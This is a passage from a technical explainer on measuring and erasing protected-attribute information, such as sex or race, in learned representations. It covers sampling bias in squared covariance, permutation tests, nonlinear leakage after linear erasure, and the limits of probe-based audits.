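To see how large they are, take one feature and treat the averages as known. The sample covariance is the average of n products (Z_j − E[Z_j])(S − p). Under independence, each product has an expected value of zero and a variance of Var(Z_j)Var(S). The average of n such products has a variance of Var(Z_j)Var(S)/n, which is also the expected square of the sample covariance. Adding up over features gives

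E[sample squared covariance] ≈ Var(S) × (Var(Z₁) + … + Var(Z_d)) / n.

The table gives this expected value for standardised features and two equally large groups.

| People | 10 features | 768 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.00025 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.000025 | 0.0019 |

Many image and language models produce 768 features. With that many features and 1,000 people, chance alone yields a total squared covariance of about 0.19, about three times the 0.0625 that a real gap of one standard deviation in one feature would add.

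Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove a general result for two independent representations with d_x and d_y uncorrelated features of variance one. If the covariances use n − 1 as the divisor, the expected sum of their squares is exactly d_x·d_y/(n − 1).

R² is even more vulnerable to sampling noise when there are many features. If we shuffle the attribute at random, the expected R² is d/(n − 1) for d features and n people, or 0.77 for 768 features and 1,000 people. With 999 linearly independent features, the regression fits any attribute of those 1,000 people perfectly. Chen and Qin (2010) make the same point about tests that compare group averages in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*. Dividing by the covariance matrix helps with few features but hurts with many, because the sample matrix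 estimates the true one poorly.

Tello Ayala and colleagues stabilise the matrix by adding a constant to each feature's variance, and they choose a larger constant when the sample is small relative to the number of features. The larger constant used for small training batches shrinks the estimated correlations, so a cut-off chosen on batches does not carry over to the full dataset.

Normalised similarity scores have the same bias. Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with unrelated random tables of up to 250,000 columns. The usual estimate of CKA, one such score, climbed towards its maximum of 1 as the number of columns grew. When they compared image classifiers with magnetic recordings of people's brains, shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images did not change the usual estimate.

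CKA is much less biased when it compares a representation with a single attribute rather than with a table of many columns. Murphy and colleagues' approximation gives a score of about 0.02 for 768 random features and 1,000 people. But a real gap of one standard deviation in one feature would add less than 0.01, so most of the score would still come from chance.

### A baseline from shuffled labels

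An auditor can measure the chance level directly with a permutation test:

1. Compute the squared covariance of Z with the real column for S.
2. Shuffle the column for S at random, leave Z unchanged, and compute the value again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example K = 999.
4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

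Shuffling the protected attribute S across people keeps the group sizes and every correlation among the features of the representation Z, but breaks the link between each person's Z and S. The average squared covariance across shuffles estimates how much of the unshuffled value is sampling noise.

With six applicants, there are only 15 ways to choose which two have S = 1, so we can list them all. The squared covariance averages 0.16 over these arrangements. The actual arrangement gives 0.44, the highest of the 15, so the p-value is 1/15, or 0.067. With only six people split this way, even the strongest association cannot reach the customary threshold of 0.05.

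Gröger and colleagues tested such baselines on independent random data with 128 to 4,096 rows and 128 to 2,048 features. Raw scores rose with the ratio of features to rows, while calibrated scores stayed at zero and the false alarm rate stayed at or below the intended 5%. Earlier work had reported that image and language models become more alike as they become more capable. Calibration lowered the correlation between the language models' capability and linear CKA from 0.86 to 0.45.

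The calibrated score subtracts the 95th percentile of the shuffled values and sets any negative result to zero. This is sensible for detecting an association, but it understates the size of a weak one. To estimate the size, an auditor should subtract the average shuffled value instead.

A permutation test assumes that rows are interchangeable when the attribute and the representation are unrelated. If some people appear in several rows, the auditor must keep each person's rows together when shuffling. An auditor who searches 12 layers of a network and reports the highest value should repeat the search after each shuffle, using the same shuffle for every layer. A developer who tries 50 encoders and keeps the one with the lowest value should measure that encoder again on new people, because chance probably made its value too low.

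The number of shuffles matters too. He, Li and colleagues (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026) used shuffled labels to find how well a probe could appear to work by chance among people with the same outcome. The 97.5th percentile of the probe's AUROC was 0.52 for photos of celebrities and 0.58 for chest X-rays. The X-ray figure comes from only 20 shuffles, too few to locate that percentile precisely.

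### Removing the bias from the estimate

The bias arises because the squared distance between two sample averages includes each person's features multiplied by themselves. Those products are positive whether or not the groups differ. Chen and Qin drop them and keep only products between different people. This is equivalent to computing

D² = ‖μ̂₁ − μ̂₀‖² − V₁/n₁ − V₀/n₀,

where μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are the sample averages of the two groups, n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes, and V₁ and V₀ are the variances of all features added up within each group (with n₁ − 1 and n₀ − 1 as divisors). The expected value of D² is the true squared distance. Multiplying by p²(1 − p)² converts it into a squared covariance.

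For the six applicants, the uncorrected squared distance is 9. The feature variances add up to 4 in the group of two and 2 in the group of four. Dividing each sum by its group size and subtracting both results from 9 gives D² = 9 − 4/2 − 2/4 = 6.5. This correction lowers the squared covariance from 0.44 to 0.32.

Song and colleagues derive the corresponding correction for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which generalises squared covariance by first transforming both variables. Let K be a table of similarities between every two people's representations, and L a table of similarities between their attributes. With zeros on the diagonals of both tables, so that nobody is compared with themselves, the unbiased estimate is

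[tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀKL1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

where 1 stands for a column of ones and tr for the sum of the diagonal entries. If similarity is simply the product zᵢᵀzⱼ or sᵢsⱼ, this estimates the squared covariance itself.

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applies the estimator to 25,000 samples with 1,024 or 2,048 features, and a check with shuffled pairs gave a CKA of at most 0.00054. According to the paper, the bias is worst when features outnumber samples, but the correction is valid at any ratio. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where researchers observe only some of the features.

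Unbiased estimates of squared covariance are sometimes negative, although the true value cannot be. A negative estimate means the sample shows less association than expected by chance. It does not establish independence, and *MIRCID* (2026), a study of drug mechanisms, gives the same caution about its own corrected scores.

### Confidence intervals

When the features are uncorrelated, chance values of the squared covariance are large but vary little from sample to sample, so removing the bias helps greatly. For 768 uncorrelated features and two groups of 500, Chen and Qin's variance formula implies that the corrected squared covariance has a standard deviation of about 0.01 if the features are independent of the attribute. A true value of 0.0625 is then easy to detect, even though it is only a third of the bias. Correlated features have correlated errors, which make the estimate noisier.

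If the groups really differ, uncertainty about the size of the difference adds to the variance. With a true difference of one standard deviation in one feature, the standard error rises to about 0.013, and a typical 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.09.

The bootstrap, which resamples people with replacement and recomputes the statistic each time, adds a second round of sampling noise to the noise already in the data. In the example with 1,000 people and no true association, the uncorrected value is about 0.19 and the bootstrap values cluster around 0.38. An interval taken directly from the bootstrap values would exclude both the true value of zero and the original estimate. The corrected formula does not solve this, because resampling repeats some people in the sample, and the formula treats the copies as different people.

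A simpler approach is to split the people randomly into two halves, compute the list of covariances in each half, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add up the products. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the expected result is the true squared covariance.

Variation between fits of the representation is a separate source of uncertainty. For ordinary PLS, De-Diego and colleagues report standard deviations over three random splits that are about half the average on all six datasets. On Adult Income, the squared covariance with sex is 0.135 ± 0.065. Diabetes has about a hundred times as many records as German Credit, so its sampling noise should be several times smaller relative to the average. Sampling noise therefore cannot explain why the relative spread is so similar across datasets. The method of combining components may be responsible.

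On German Credit, the squared covariance with age was 0.0055 at η = 1, 0.0078 at η = 2 and 0.0062 at η = 10, with standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.005. These values do not show that a higher penalty had any further effect. They may also be close to the chance level, since seven independent components with a variance of one, measured on 300 people split into equal groups, would produce about 0.006.

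### People the representation has not seen

No correction makes the fitting data suitable for an audit, because LEACE sets the covariance to exactly zero on the people used to fit it, even if it is not zero for other people. He and colleagues tested erasure on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photos. After erasure, linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data but averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new photos, depending on the image model.

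They explain the difference with an approximate calculation. After whitening, let δ be the true difference between the group averages and δ̂ = δ + ξ its estimate, where ξ is sampling error. Each entry of ξ has a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). The eraser removes the direction of δ̂, which is slightly wrong, so part of δ survives. If the original difference is large compared with the error, the squared length of what survives is about

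(d − 1) / (np(1 − p)).

The residual therefore depends on the number of features per person in the fitting data, and a stronger original signal does not make it larger. With 768 features, 1,000 people and equal groups, it is about 3.1. Multiplying by p²(1 − p)² gives a squared covariance of 0.19, the same as the chance covariance under independence. Here, however, the covariance is real, because sampling error during fitting left a lasting difference between the groups. Only a larger fitting sample would reduce that difference.

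If the groups are normally distributed, a probe using the exact direction of this residual would have an AUROC of 0.89. He et al. treat such figures as a rough upper limit, because an attacker must estimate the direction too. Their photo experiments used about 93,000 images to fit each eraser. With that many images and equal-sized groups, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.55, close to what they measured.

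An auditor who tests the eraser fitted to 1,000 people on 1,000 new ones should expect an uncorrected squared covariance of about 0.38, half from the real residual and half from noise in the audit. Subtracting the average shuffled value leaves the real residual of 0.19. On the fitting data, the same subtraction would give −0.19, because the eraser has already removed the noise along with the signal. If the developer also used data to choose η or the number of components, the auditor needs a third set of people whose data was used neither for that choice nor for fitting.

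## How does squared covariance miss nonlinear dependence?

Squared covariance misses any difference between the groups that leaves their averages equal, even if an auditor rescales the features, corrects for sampling noise and tests on new people.

### Three cases worked by hand

Suppose a representation has a single feature, Z, which takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal chance, and S = Z². Everyone with Z = 0 then has S = 0 and everyone else has S = 1, so Z determines S completely. But since Z³ equals Z for these values,

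Cov(Z, S) = E[Z × Z²] − E[Z]E[Z²] = E[Z³] − 0 = 0.

Within the group S = 1, the values −1 and 1 cancel, so both groups average zero. To recover S, a model only has to test whether Z is far from zero in either direction. A decision tree can do that with cuts at −0.5 and 0.5, and a neural network can do it with two hidden units, one for positive values and one for negative.

In another case, Z follows a bell curve centred on zero in two equally large groups, with a standard deviation of 1 when S = 0 and 3 when S = 1. The covariance of Z with S is again zero. The average of Z² is 1 in one group and 9 in the other, so

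Cov(Z², S) = 0.25 × (9 − 1) = 2.

The best guess is S = 1 when |Z| exceeds 1.57, the point where the two curves cross, and S = 0 otherwise. This rule is right for 88% of the narrower group and 60% of the wider one, or 74% overall. Any model that can make the same prediction for very high and very low values of Z can learn this rule.

Small differences in spread add up across features, just as small differences in averages do. If two groups have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 on one feature, the best rule for guessing the group from that feature is right only 54% of the time. With a hundred such features, independent of one another within each group, a rule based on the sum of their squares is right 90% of the time.

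The last case is the earlier example of four equal clusters, in which two features are each −1 or 1 and S = 1 when they share a sign. Within either group, each feature is still −1 or 1 with equal chance, so each on its own is independent of S. A histogram of either feature would look the same for both groups. Yet the product Z₁Z₂ equals 1 when S = 1 and −1 when S = 0, and its covariance with S is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

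Only a model that combines features can fully exploit the shared signs. Under log loss, a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature learns nothing from these signs, however flexible the curves are. Neural networks and kernel methods can learn the pattern. A decision tree can represent it but may have trouble finding it, because the usual algorithm chooses each split for its immediate benefit, and no first split on either feature improves the prediction.

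The table shows how often the best rule of each kind guesses S correctly.

| Case | Same guess for everyone | Linear score with a cut-off | Any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = Z² | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Standard deviations of 1 and 3 | 50% | 62% | 74% |
| Shared signs | 50% | 75% | 100% |

An auditor could detect all three patterns by adding squares and pairwise products to the list of features, but could still miss a more complicated one. For example, if three features are each −1 or 1 and S depends on the sign of their product, every feature, square and pairwise product has zero covariance with S.

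### When zero covariance is enough

Zero covariance does imply independence when Z and S are jointly normal, which means that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Averages, variances and covariances determine a joint normal distribution, so if the covariances between Z and S are zero, they cannot be linked in any other way. This could apply to a numerical attribute such as age. It isn't enough for each variable to follow a bell curve separately. Suppose S is a standardised age that follows a bell curve, and Z equals S or −S depending on a fair coin flip. Then Z also follows a bell curve and has zero covariance with S, but anyone who sees Z knows how far the person is from the average age.

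A binary attribute cannot be jointly normal with the representation Z, but zero covariance still rules out all leakage if Z is normally distributed within each group, with the same variances and correlations in both. The groups can then differ only in their averages, which are equal when the covariance is zero. An auditor can check part of this condition by comparing the features' variances and correlations between groups.

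Zero covariance also rules out dependence if Z is a single yes-or-no feature, because its average in a group is the probability of a yes. The same is true if Z only records which of several clusters a person belongs to, with one 0-or-1 feature per cluster. Zero covariance does not rule out dependence if Z has several yes-or-no features that can vary separately, as the example of the shared signs shows.

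### What neural networks recover after linear erasure

In the most direct test on real data, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*) applied LEACE, an edit that brings the covariance to zero on the fitting data, to three kinds of text representation. They then trained small neural networks to predict the attribute from the edited vectors.

The roughly 400,000 biographies are of the kind described earlier and are encoded with BERT. The 176,000 tweets are encoded with DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emoji, and their race label is a proxy based on dialect. The roughly 22,000 words come from GloVe, which assigns each word one fixed vector.

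| Data and encoder | Attribute | Accuracy before | Accuracy after LEACE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, BERT | Gender | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Tweets, DeepMoji | Race (by dialect) | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50.0% |
| Words, GloVe | Male- or female-biased | 100.0% | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| Words, GloVe | Male-biased, female-biased or neutral | 100.0% | 81.1% | 33.3% |

On the biographies, the network kept 98% of its advantage over chance. Sampling error in the eraser cannot explain this, because the formula in the previous section implies that with roughly 260,000 biographies for fitting and 768 features, the leftover linear difference would give an AUROC of only about 0.53. The GloVe figures are somewhat artificial because the dataset's creators chose the words by their position along a gender direction.

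LEACE made gender harder to learn, but less so than the strongest nonlinear methods. Saillenfest and Lemberger report description length, the number of bits needed to send the gender labels to someone who already has the vectors. It is short when a probe learns the labels quickly. For the biographies, LEACE raised it from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits, while the strongest nonlinear methods raised it above 190 kilobits.

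The remaining information also affected decisions. Neural networks that classified the tweets as happy or sad had a parity gap, summed over both labels, of 0.26 before erasure, 0.17 after LEACE, and 0.04 after KRaM, a nonlinear erasure method. In chest X-rays, too, Askari and Golnari's nonlinear probe still recovered sex almost perfectly after LEACE.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, used stronger probes. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers three times, trained a support vector machine (a classifier that can draw curved boundaries) with seven settings, and reported the highest of the ten accuracies. Their comparison included five earlier methods, but not LEACE. Four were nonlinear, and the only linear one was INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier for S and removes the direction it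 uses.

For BERT vectors of biographies, accuracy in predicting gender started at 99.4%, and the best of the five earlier methods left it about 8 points above the chance level of 53.7%. For tweets labelled by whether they mention another user, accuracy in predicting race started at about 80%, and the best earlier method left it 12 points above the chance level of 50%. After the researchers fine-tuned BERT for the task, the remaining gaps were 12 to 14 points. Their own method, Obliviator, reduced accuracy to about chance in every setting.

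In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) used a network with five hidden layers as the probe and took the highest accuracy from three training runs. On the BERT biographies, their method cut the probe's accuracy at predicting gender from about 99.4% to 54.7%, one percentage point above chance. They compared their method with INLP but not with LEACE, so the table above remains the clearest evidence about representations with exactly zero covariance.

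### Why linear erasure in a kernel feature space is not enough

One way to catch nonlinear patterns that linear erasure misses is to compute many nonlinear features of Z and apply linear erasure to those. Kernel methods make this practical. A kernel is a similarity score between two people, and using one is equivalent to replacing Z with a list of nonlinear features, φ(Z), which can be infinitely long. Two earlier methods, kSAL and Kernelized Concept Erasure, erase S from such a list.

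Suppose φ(Z) = (Z, Z²) for the groups with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The average of Z is the same in both groups, but the average of Z² is 1 in one and 9 in the other. LEACE therefore leaves Z unchanged and replaces Z² with its overall average, 5, for everyone. Both features now have zero covariance with S, but anyone who has Z can recompute Z², and the rule based on |Z| is still right 74% of the time.

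Measuring covariance with a longer list of nonlinear features can still miss some dependence. Akbari and colleagues note that erasure in a kernel feature space protects only against models that are linear in that space. An attacker could still recover the attribute by applying another nonlinear function to the erased features.

Linear erasure of S from kernel features φ(Z) does not guarantee that the result is independent of S, even with a Gaussian kernel. With that kernel, two groups that have the same average φ(Z) must have identical distributions of Z, so Z would be independent of S if the original φ(Z) had equal averages. But erasure edits φ(Z) to produce a new list of features, and equal averages of those features do not determine their spread or shape, just as equal averages of Z do not determine the spread or shape of Z. According to Akbari and colleagues, linear erasure in the feature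 space would guarantee independence only if φ(Z) were approximately normal.

Obliviator deals with this by testing the output of the edit instead of its input. It trains a small neural network to transform the representation, applies new nonlinear features to the result, and penalises their squared covariance with S. This penalty is HSIC, the generalisation of squared covariance from the previous section. Other terms reward the network for keeping the output associated with the original representation and, when labels are available, with the target Y.

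After each round of training, Obliviator looks for functions of the output that covary strongly with the original representation and the target but have zero covariance with S. The values of those functions become the input for the next round. Akbari and colleagues also trained one network without these rounds, but the accuracy of predicting S from its output never fell to chance.

### What nonlinear erasure costs

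Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, shows the downside most clearly because the user can choose how much to remove. It looks for a lower-dimensional projection of the representation that makes the groups' whole distributions as similar as possible. In the version below, they ran LEACE before LEOPARD. All rows are for gender and profession in the BERT biographies.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
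|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE (767 of 768 dimensions) | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD, 350 dimensions | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| LEOPARD, 250 dimensions | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |

LEACE removed one dimension and barely reduced the profession classifier's accuracy. But that classifier was a neural network, so it could recover information about profession nonlinearly, as the probe did for gender. He and colleagues note that a linear eraser's protection and the task accuracy lost to it apply to the same class of models. LEOPARD had to remove more than 600 dimensions to bring gender accuracy within three points of chance, which lowered profession accuracy by 14 points.

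Simai and colleagues found a way to reduce gender information with much less loss of profession accuracy. Their encoder compresses each vector into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the original vector from the code and the person's gender. Since the decoder already receives gender, the code does not need to include it, and an HSIC penalty raises the training loss when the code depends on gender. Profession accuracy fell from 80.5% to 72.3%, with gender accuracy at 54.7%.

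At a gender accuracy of about 56%, their method kept about 74% profession accuracy. Obliviator kept about 61% when it could use profession labels and 56% when it could not. They ran each method with five random seeds and reported the run with the best trade-off, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

When the attribute and the target are related, erasing the attribute unavoidably loses some accuracy on the target. Akbari and colleagues tested this on tweets by changing how often each dialect appeared with each sentiment. In the most skewed version, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad tweets were in African American English. The table shows sentiment accuracy before erasure and after Obliviator had reduced accuracy at predicting race to 55%.

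| Happy tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Erasure removed little of what the classifier had been using when dialect and sentiment were not associated, but most of it when the association was strong. Simai and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated data. As they increased the dependence between the attribute and one hidden variable, that variable became harder to recover after erasure, while two unrelated variables stayed almost intact. Their proof that a perfect version of the method removes only the attribute assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of it, but profession is not independent of gender.

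How much accuracy is lost by erasing an attribute also depends on the encoder. With vectors from DeepSeek, a larger language model, and with profession labels available, Obliviator erased gender with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues infer that the loss can reflect how a model represents gender and profession together, and not just how they are related in the world.

Even these methods may leave traces of S. Simai and colleagues used HSIC with shuffled labels to test whether their codes for the tweets about mentions still depended on race. They drew 20 separate samples of 1,000 tweets and 20 of 5,000. The test detected race in none of the smaller samples and in 13 of the larger ones. In the original BERT vectors, it had detected race in every sample, even with 1,000 tweets. The codes therefore still depend weakly on race, and a company with a large dataset might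 be able to exploit this.

### The argument from linear encoding

Despite these results, there is a serious case for checking only linear dependence. Suppose an encoder represents S by adding a fixed vector v whenever S = 1, and everything else in the representation is a vector R that is independent of S. Then

Z = S·v + R.

The group averages differ by exactly v, so the squared covariance is zero only if v is zero. If R is associated with S, the two parts could cancel, but only by coincidence unless someone trained the model to make them cancel. Squared covariance is therefore a good detector for an encoder that works this way.

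Many researchers believe that neural networks encode concepts as directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found linear directions for gender in Llama 2, for political leaning in three language models, and for sentiment, truthfulness and other features. Theoretical work also suggests that standard language model training encourages linear structure in the last layer.

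*It's How You Ask* (2026) used linear probes to detect gender cues in prompts to Llama 3.2. The probes easily detected whether a prompt's writing style was associated with women or with men, but were much worse at detecting the gender of the name at the end. This matched the model's behaviour, since the writing style affected its answers and the name did not. However, linear probes cannot show whether the model encoded the name's gender nonlinearly.

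The hypothesis that models encode features linearly has known exceptions. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear encoding makes sense only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Studies have also used "gender" to mean different features, such as the difference between "king" and "queen" in one and biased assumptions about nurses in another. A linear direction for gender in Llama 2 is therefore only weak evidence about how a lender's encoder represents sex.

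One of the survey's examples resembles the shared-sign case. Researchers trained a network on moves from the board game Othello and used linear probes to read the board from its internal state. The probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when classifying stones by whether they belonged to the player about to move. A stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is and which colour that player has. The network contained the information needed to work out the colour, but it linearly encoded whose stone it was instead.

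A feature stored as a linear direction may also be hard to recover with a linear model. Networks can store far more features than they have neurons, so the directions overlap and interfere with one another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a network represents features linearly from the claim that a linear model can recover them, and proves that nonlinear decoding has a measurable advantage.

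Finding one direction for an attribute does not rule out other traces of it. On the BERT biographies, LEACE removed the only direction that covaried with gender, but a neural network still predicted gender correctly 98.6% of the time. After an edit, as after a penalty, a low squared covariance is therefore weaker evidence that the attribute is gone.

Removing linear signals first is still worthwhile. Saillenfest and Lemberger ran LEOPARD with and without LEACE. Using LEOPARD alone, they brought gender accuracy down to 59%, but only 10 dimensions remained and profession accuracy was 53%. When they applied LEACE first, they reached 60% gender accuracy with 250 dimensions and a profession accuracy of 70%.

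## How does squared covariance compare with training a probe?

A probe can find nonlinear dependence that squared covariance misses. But its result depends on how the auditor builds and trains it, so two auditors may reach different conclusions from the same data, whereas computing squared covariance would give them the same number.

### The steps of a probe audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the lender's representation reveals applicants' sex.

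1. Freeze the encoder and compute Z for people whose data played no part in training it.
2. Divide these people into a training set, a validation set and a test set. If someone has several applications, keep them all in the same set. Otherwise the probe may succeed by recognising the person.
3. Train several probes on the training set to predict S from Z, such as logistic regressions and neural networks of different sizes.
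4. Keep the probe that predicts S best on the validation set.
5. Run that probe once on the test set, and compare its accuracy or AUROC with the chance level.

The chance level is 0.5 for AUROC. For accuracy, it is the share of people in the largest group, so accuracy can hide leakage when the groups are very unequal. Suppose one group makes up 5% of applicants, and a feature follows a bell curve in both groups, with averages one standard deviation apart. The best probe is right 95.01% of the time, and always predicting the larger group is right 95% of the time, but the probe's AUROC is 0.76. Sampling equal numbers from each group avoids the problem.

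A probe accuracy only slightly above 50% can still matter, because a later model could use the probe's predictions as its decisions. With two equal groups, the gap in approval rates would then be twice the amount by which the accuracy exceeds 50%, as in the earlier bell-curve example. If the probe is right for 56% of each group, the later model would approve 56% of one group and 44% of the other, a gap of 12 percentage points.

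### How a probe's error relates to correlation

Probes and squared covariance both measure how strongly S is associated with functions of Z, but they consider different functions. To see the connection, take any function f and let the auditor predict S with a + b·f(Z), choosing a and b to minimise the average squared error. The best a makes the average error zero, which leaves

Var(S) − 2b·Cov(f(Z), S) + b²·Var(f(Z)).

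This is smallest when b = Cov(f(Z), S) / Var(f(Z)), where it equals

Var(S) × (1 − Corr(f(Z), S)²).

Now suppose the auditor searches a class of functions that is closed under rescaling and shifting, so that whenever it contains f, it also contains a + b·f. Linear functions have this property, and so do neural networks with a linear output layer. The best probe in the class then leaves a share of

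1 − ρ²

of the variance of S unexplained, where ρ² is the largest squared correlation between S and any function in the class. Training a probe on squared error is therefore a search for the function of Z that correlates most strongly with S.

For linear probes, ρ² is the R² from the section on scale, where it served as a scale-free alternative to squared covariance. Squared covariance requires no search because it only sums each feature's squared covariance with S. Among the six applicants, only Z₁ has a nonzero covariance with S, and Z₁ alone leaves 25% of the variance of S unexplained. The best linear probe uses −0.3Z₁ + 0.2Z₂ and leaves 10% unexplained, while a decision tree that splits Z₁ between 3 and 4 leaves none unexplained.

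The difference is larger when the groups have the same average. In the bell-curve example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, a linear probe explains none of the variance of S, while a probe that also receives Z² explains 16%. The best possible function, which gives the probability that S = 1 at each value of Z, explains 31%. A neural network with enough training data could come close to that.

Auditors usually train classifiers on log loss instead of squared error, so the identity does not describe their probes exactly. Even so, the best function in a larger class predicts S at least as well as the best function in a smaller one.

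### Training an encoder against a correlation

*Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* (Adeli, Zhao et al., 2019) trains an encoder to reduce the squared correlation between a probe's predictions and the attribute. One application was detecting HIV from brain scans. HIV accelerates brain ageing, so a model might learn to recognise age instead of the disease.

Some earlier methods rewarded the encoder for increasing the probe's squared error, but the encoder can increase this error without limit while removing no information. Suppose a probe predicts everyone's age perfectly, and the encoder then shifts the representation so that every prediction is 100 years too high. The squared error rises from 0 to 10,000, but the predictions still rank everyone correctly by age.

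Squared correlation closes this loophole because shifting or rescaling the predictions does not change it. In each round of training, Adeli and colleagues first train the encoder and the classifier on the main task. Next, they hold the encoder fixed and train the probe to raise the squared correlation between true and predicted values of the attribute. Finally, they hold the probe fixed and train the encoder to lower that correlation. Correlation is defined over a set of people, so they compute it over each training batch, which makes it noisy when batches are small. In a batch of 64 people, even predictions unrelated to the attribute have an expected squared correlation of about 0.016.

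Adeli and colleagues prove that every function of Z has zero covariance with S exactly when the average of S is the same at every value of Z. The main step uses the function g(Z) = E[S | Z], whose covariance with S equals its own variance. If that covariance is zero, g must be constant.

For a binary attribute, the average of S is the probability that S = 1, so if that average is the same for every value of Z, then Z and S are independent. The result is weaker for a numerical attribute such as age, because people with different values of Z can have the same average age but different spreads. Adeli and colleagues overlook this when they conclude that yes-or-no decisions computed from Z would be fully independent of the attribute. Suppose Z = 1 for applicants aged 20 or 60, in equal numbers, and Z = 0 for applicants aged 40. Both groups have an average age of 40, so every function of Z has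 zero covariance with age. But a lender that approves applicants with Z = 1 approves everyone aged 20 or 60 and refuses everyone aged 40.

The theorem also requires zero covariance for every function of Z, but training tests only the function the probe has learned so far. Adeli and colleagues therefore assume that the probe can approximate any function. Experiments with other adversarial methods show that an adversary used in training can be far from meeting this assumption.

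### Why a failed probe proves little

A probe's log loss gives only a lower limit on how much information Z contains about S, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, prove. Let H(S) be the uncertainty about S before anyone sees Z, and let L be the probe's average log loss. Write p(S|Z) for the true probability of a person's group given Z, and q(S|Z) for the probability that the probe assigns to it. Then

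I(S; Z) − (H(S) − L) = E[log(p(S|Z) / q(S|Z))] ≥ 0.

The expression in the middle is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. With two equal groups, H(S) is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.95 bits shows that Z contains at least 0.05 bits about S, but the true amount could be as high as 1 bit. (L must be the loss on the whole population. A test set estimates it, while the loss on the training set is usually too low.)

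A probe's performance gives only a lower limit on the information about S in Z, so it can help an auditor prove that a representation leaks but can't help a developer prove that it doesn't. A high loss may mean that Z contains little about S or that the probe is poor. An encoder trained against a probe can therefore raise that probe's loss without removing the information from Z.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed this with tweets. They trained encoders to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. They then froze each encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. The table shows the new probe's accuracy for encoders trained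 with and without the adversary.

| Attribute and main task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race, mentions | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender, mentions | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age, mentions | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender and age, adversarial training removed little of what a new probe could recover, even though the training adversary performed at chance. A likely explanation is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains, whereas a new probe trains on a fixed representation. Elazar and Goldberg also tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units and several adversaries at once. These changes helped, but none removed all the demographic information.

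The probe for race reached 59.7% accuracy instead of 56.0% on 166,000 tweets not used to train the encoder. The encoder evidently hid race more thoroughly in its training tweets than in new ones, so an auditor who reuses those training tweets can underestimate leakage.

Newer adversarial methods have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues tested six of them on motion recordings from 24 people, with gender and identity as the attributes to hide. On their scale, 0% means a classifier did no better than always guessing the most common answer, and 100% means it did as well as one trained on the original recordings. For gender, the adversaries used in training scored 0% to 18%, but newly trained classifiers scored 56% to 66%. For identity, the adversaries scored at most 7%, and the new classifiers scored 31% to 50%.

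Their own method, PASS, uses no adversary. It replaces each recording with another from a fixed collection, chosen at random with learned probabilities. A newly trained classifier scored 0% for both attributes. This is also a probe result, so a better classifier might still detect them. On face photos, where they hid whether the person was male, the score was 4.9%.

One way to test whether a probe failed because it was too small is to train a larger one. In *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, Klein and Nabi (2025) trained a representation of celebrity photos to hide people's identities, then doubled the probe's capacity. The probe's accuracy at identifying people rose from 0.7% to 0.9%. Both figures are well above the roughly 0.01% expected from random guessing among the dataset's 10,177 people. Doubling the capacity is a mild test, and Klein and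 Nabi note that no experiment can guarantee privacy against every unseen attacker.

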